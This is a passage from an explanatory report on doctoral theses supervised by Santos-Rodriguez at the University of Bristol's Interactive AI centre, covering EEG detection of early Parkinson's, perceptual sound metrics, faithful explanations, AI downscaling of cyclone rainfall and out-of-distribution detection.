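Santos-Rodriguez influenced the Interactive AI centre most directly through its students. His University of Bristol staff profile lists 17 theses he supervised, but it gives only their titles, and the students who wrote them may have belonged to other doctoral programmes.

The University of Bristol published the centre's students in five lists, *2019 Cohort* to *2023 Cohort*, which included 44 people in mid-2025. Only one of the 17 theses can be matched to a name with certainty. According to the university's record, Amarpal Sahota wrote *Bridging Neuroscience and Machine Learning* (2025). Santos-Rodriguez and Zahraa Abdallah, the centre's industry liaison, supervised it.

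A second student, Matt Clifford, describes himself on his personal website, *Matt Clifford*, as a final-year PhD student in Interactive AI under Santos-Rodriguez. Two more theses, on sound and on tropical storms, are probably by Tashi Namgyal and Emily Vosper, whose work they closely match.

| Cohort | Students named | Supervised by Santos-Rodriguez |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 | Emily Vosper (probable) |
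| 2020 | 10 | Amarpal Sahota (confirmed), Tashi Namgyal (probable) |
| 2021 | 10 | Matt Clifford (confirmed by his own account) |
| 2022 | 7 | None established |
| 2023 | 11 | None established |

He therefore supervised at least two of the 44, and probably four. The number may be higher, since students who started in 2022 and 2023 would normally finish in 2026 and 2027, and few of their theses could be on his profile yet. Even two is a fair share in a pool of more than 100 supervisors, because the average would be less than one student each even if every student had two supervisors.

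### Sahota: Parkinson's disease in brain signals

Sahota worked on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It is fairly cheap and needs no surgery. Doctors use it widely to study sleep and detect epilepsy, but have used it little for the early stages of diseases such as Parkinson's.

Sahota introduced a dataset covering healthy people, people with early Parkinson's, people with REM sleep behaviour disorder and people with both conditions. People with the sleep disorder act out their dreams. They are of interest because a substantial proportion of those who have it without a known cause later develop Parkinson-like symptoms or cognitive impairment.

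In the main experiment, Sahota tried to tell early Parkinson's patients from healthy people. He first used general methods for classifying signals, with no knowledge of the brain built in, but they did no better than dummy models, which ignore the recording and guess. He then gave the system measurements that neuroscientists already use, such as the strength of the signal in each frequency band and how closely activity at different electrodes is related. Accuracy reached 86.2%, give or take 10.4 percentage points.

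A second measure, macro F1, was 80.7%, give or take 14.1 points. It gives each group equal weight regardless of size, so the lower figure suggests the system did worse on one group, probably the smaller one.

These are good results for a hard problem, but the margins are wide. Sahota found that deep learning did poorly on the same task, and thought this was partly because the sample was small. The small sample is also a reason to be careful with the 86.2%. The lightest stage of sleep gave better results than waking or deeper sleep. If the same participants were used to discover that and to measure accuracy, the system would probably do worse on new patients. A clinic would also have to record people while they slept.

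Sahota, Foumani and colleagues (2025), in *KnowEEG*, extended the approach to five other tasks, including detecting emotions, mental workload and whether someone's eyes are open. Santos-Rodriguez and Abdallah were co-authors. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate 783 statistics for each electrode. A headset with 14 electrodes gives 783 × 14 = 10,962 of them.
2. Discard statistics that show no reliable relationship to the answer. At the usual 5% threshold, about 548 useless ones could pass by luck, so the researchers correct for the number of tests.
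3. Measure the connections between electrodes. Fourteen electrodes form 91 pairs, and most of the measures cover six frequency bands, which gives 546 values. The researchers try nine measures and keep the one that works best on a separate set of recordings.
4. Train a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Each tree gets a random selection from both sets of features.

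The selection in the last step stops the larger set from crowding out the smaller one. If the second step kept every feature, a tree that drew 107 of them from a single pool would get only about five connection values on average. *KnowEEG* instead draws from each set separately, taking the square root of that set's size, so the tree would get about 105 electrode statistics and 23 connection values.

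The five datasets contained between 12,000 and 410,000 short recordings. Sahota and colleagues report that their method matched or beat leading deep learning models without needing graphics processors, the specialised chips such models usually run on. The thesis contains the stronger claim that the method outperformed these models.

The forest also ranks the features by how much they contributed. When the task was to tell open eyes from closed ones, the important features came from the back of the head, where the brain processes vision. This is a sensible check because neuroscientists already know which features should matter. They know much less about early Parkinson's, so a wrong ranking there would be harder to spot.

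Sahota's work clearly serves the centre's aim of explainability, and it uses expert knowledge. The researchers used a single connection measure rather than mixing several because the result would be easier to interpret. But a ranking for the whole forest doesn't explain why the system classified a particular patient as ill, and the intensive care clinicians wanted something closer to that kind of explanation. The work hardly addresses user control. A specialist can choose which connection measures to try, but a doctor who disagrees with a diagnosis can't correct the system.

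### Namgyal: sketching melodies and judging sound

*MIDI-Draw* (2023), a music project that acknowledges the centre's funding for Namgyal, focuses on user control. A user draws a line that rises and falls, and a model generates a melody that roughly follows it. Novices can therefore shape a tune without knowing which notes to choose. The researchers built a web app to demonstrate the idea and called it a proof of principle. A fuller test would ask novices whether the melodies were closer to what they had in mind than those from other tools.

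Santos-Rodriguez's part is clearest in a related project on sound quality. The best way to judge the output of a generative model is to ask people, but that takes time and money. In *What You Hear Is What You See* (2023), Namgyal, Hepburn and co-authors including Santos-Rodriguez tested whether formulas designed to predict how people judge images could do the same for sound. They turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment, and applied the formulas to the pictures.

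An invented example shows why the choice of formula matters. Suppose a tiny piece of a spectrogram has the values 2, 4, 2, 4. One copy is louder throughout, and another has lost the pattern. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, is the same for both. The structural similarity index (SSIM), a common image formula, also compares the patterns. Without the small constants that prevent division by zero, it is:

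SSIM = [2m₁m₂ / (m₁² + m₂²)] × [2c / (v₁ + v₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two averages, v₁ and v₂ are the variances, and c is the covariance, which measures how much the two sets of values rise and fall together.

| Copy | Values | Euclidean distance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louder | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Flattened | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 0 |

Namgyal and colleagues also adapted one of the image formulas to the specific properties of sound. They compared the scores with human ratings of music and described the correlations as promising. *Data is Overrated* (2023), a later paper on the same approach, reports that the adapted image formulas agreed with listeners better than equivalent audio formulas did.

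The later paper tested whether such formulas could also help to train a model. The researchers trained autoencoders, which compress a signal and then try to rebuild it, only on random noise. Those trained with a perceptual formula rebuilt natural sound better than the one trained with Euclidean distance, probably because the formula already contains some information about the structure of natural signals. *The Effect of Perceptual Metrics on Music Representation Learning for Genre Classification* (2024) found that features from autoencoders trained this way also helped a simple classifier to recognise musical genres.

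This work fits the title of a thesis listed on Santos-Rodriguez's profile, "Sound Similarity Measures for Human-Centric Control and Perception in Generative Modelling". The two projects serve the aim of designing technology around people in different ways. The drawing tool gives users more control, while a formula that predicts listeners' ratings lets developers consult fewer listeners. The formula is useful for routine testing, but because it is fitted to average opinion, it may be wrong about a particular musician's taste. Neither project does much to explain how a model reached its output.

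### Clifford: when explanations go wrong

Clifford studies when an explanation added to a finished model stops being faithful to what the model does. One cause is a mismatch between the cases used to build the explanation and those used to evaluate it, and Clifford works on reducing it.

The surrogate explainers that Santos-Rodriguez taught in his 2020 tutorial can have this problem. Suppose a developer builds one from 1,000 artificial patients, of whom only 100 resemble real ones. If the explainer agrees with the original model on 95% of the unrealistic cases and 60% of the realistic ones, its overall agreement is:

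(900 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.60) / 1,000 = 91.5%

The developer would see a score above 90%, while a clinician would be using an explanation that was wrong for two in every five patients. Clifford's topic is therefore directly relevant to the centre's aims of explainability and trustworthiness, although a faithful explanation may still be hard for its user to understand.

He has also developed IQM-Vis, a toolbox for studying how human perception of images can help machine learning, and worked on classifiers for data in which one group is much larger than another. He and Jonathan Erskine, another student in the 2021 cohort, helped build the annotation interface that the Turing fellowship partly funded.

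Clifford's original plan was different. In a student profile also titled *Matt Clifford*, he proposed to make AI less wasteful by reusing models and reducing the data they need, with robot touch as the main application. He divided the plan into data, models and evaluation. "Inspecting the Machine Learning Pipeline", another title on Santos-Rodriguez's profile, would suit a thesis organised that way, but that alone does not establish that Clifford wrote it.

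### Storm rainfall: a weaker link to human-centred AI

The thesis *Through the AI of the Storm* (2024) has much less to do with interaction. Santos-Rodriguez supervised it with Dann Mitchell, Peter Watson and Laurence Aitchison. Its author is probably Vosper, who, according to the University of Bristol's *Emily Vosper*, planned to use machine learning to add local detail to climate models and represent extreme events properly.

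Climate models need very fine grids to represent the centre of a tropical cyclone, and running them at that scale takes a lot of computing power. The thesis used AI to fill in the detail. In the first experiment, the student blurred observed rainfall to a scale of about 100 km and tested several methods of restoring it to about 10 km, which meant splitting each coarse square into roughly 100 smaller ones.

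The best method was a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces rainfall maps and another learns to tell them from real ones. Its average errors were within 5% of the observations. The author then applied it to artificial storm tracks covering 360 simulated years in three climate scenarios. Using these results and population estimates, the author estimated that climate change would newly expose between 288 million and 325 million people to extreme cyclone rainfall.

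The experiment was idealised because it used blurred observations, which don't contain the mistakes a climate model would make. A small average error can also hide large errors in the heaviest rain, where overestimates in one place can cancel underestimates in another. The exposure figures are therefore less certain than their narrow range suggests.

Such figures could be very useful to people who plan for floods, so the thesis fits the aim of making AI useful to experts. It contributes little to user control or explanation. Vosper had planned to ask how *interpretable* AI could produce a reliable regional model, but the thesis's main results are about accuracy and exposure.

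### A thesis on unfamiliar data

One thesis on the profile is closer to AI safety than any of these, though its author cannot be matched to the centre. Santos-Rodriguez supervised *Representation learning for OOD detection and explanation* (2024) with Jonathan Lawry, who directed one of the centre's taught units. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning data unlike the data a model was trained on. A model trained on scans of adults may give a confident but wrong answer when given a child's scan.

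The author developed a way to detect such unfamiliar cases by comparing each new case with its nearest neighbours in the data, and it beat several existing methods. The thesis also explains these cases with counterfactuals, which show how a case would have to change for the model to treat it as familiar. The counterfactuals were more realistic than those from the comparison methods. A person could use this kind of detection to judge when to take over from a system.
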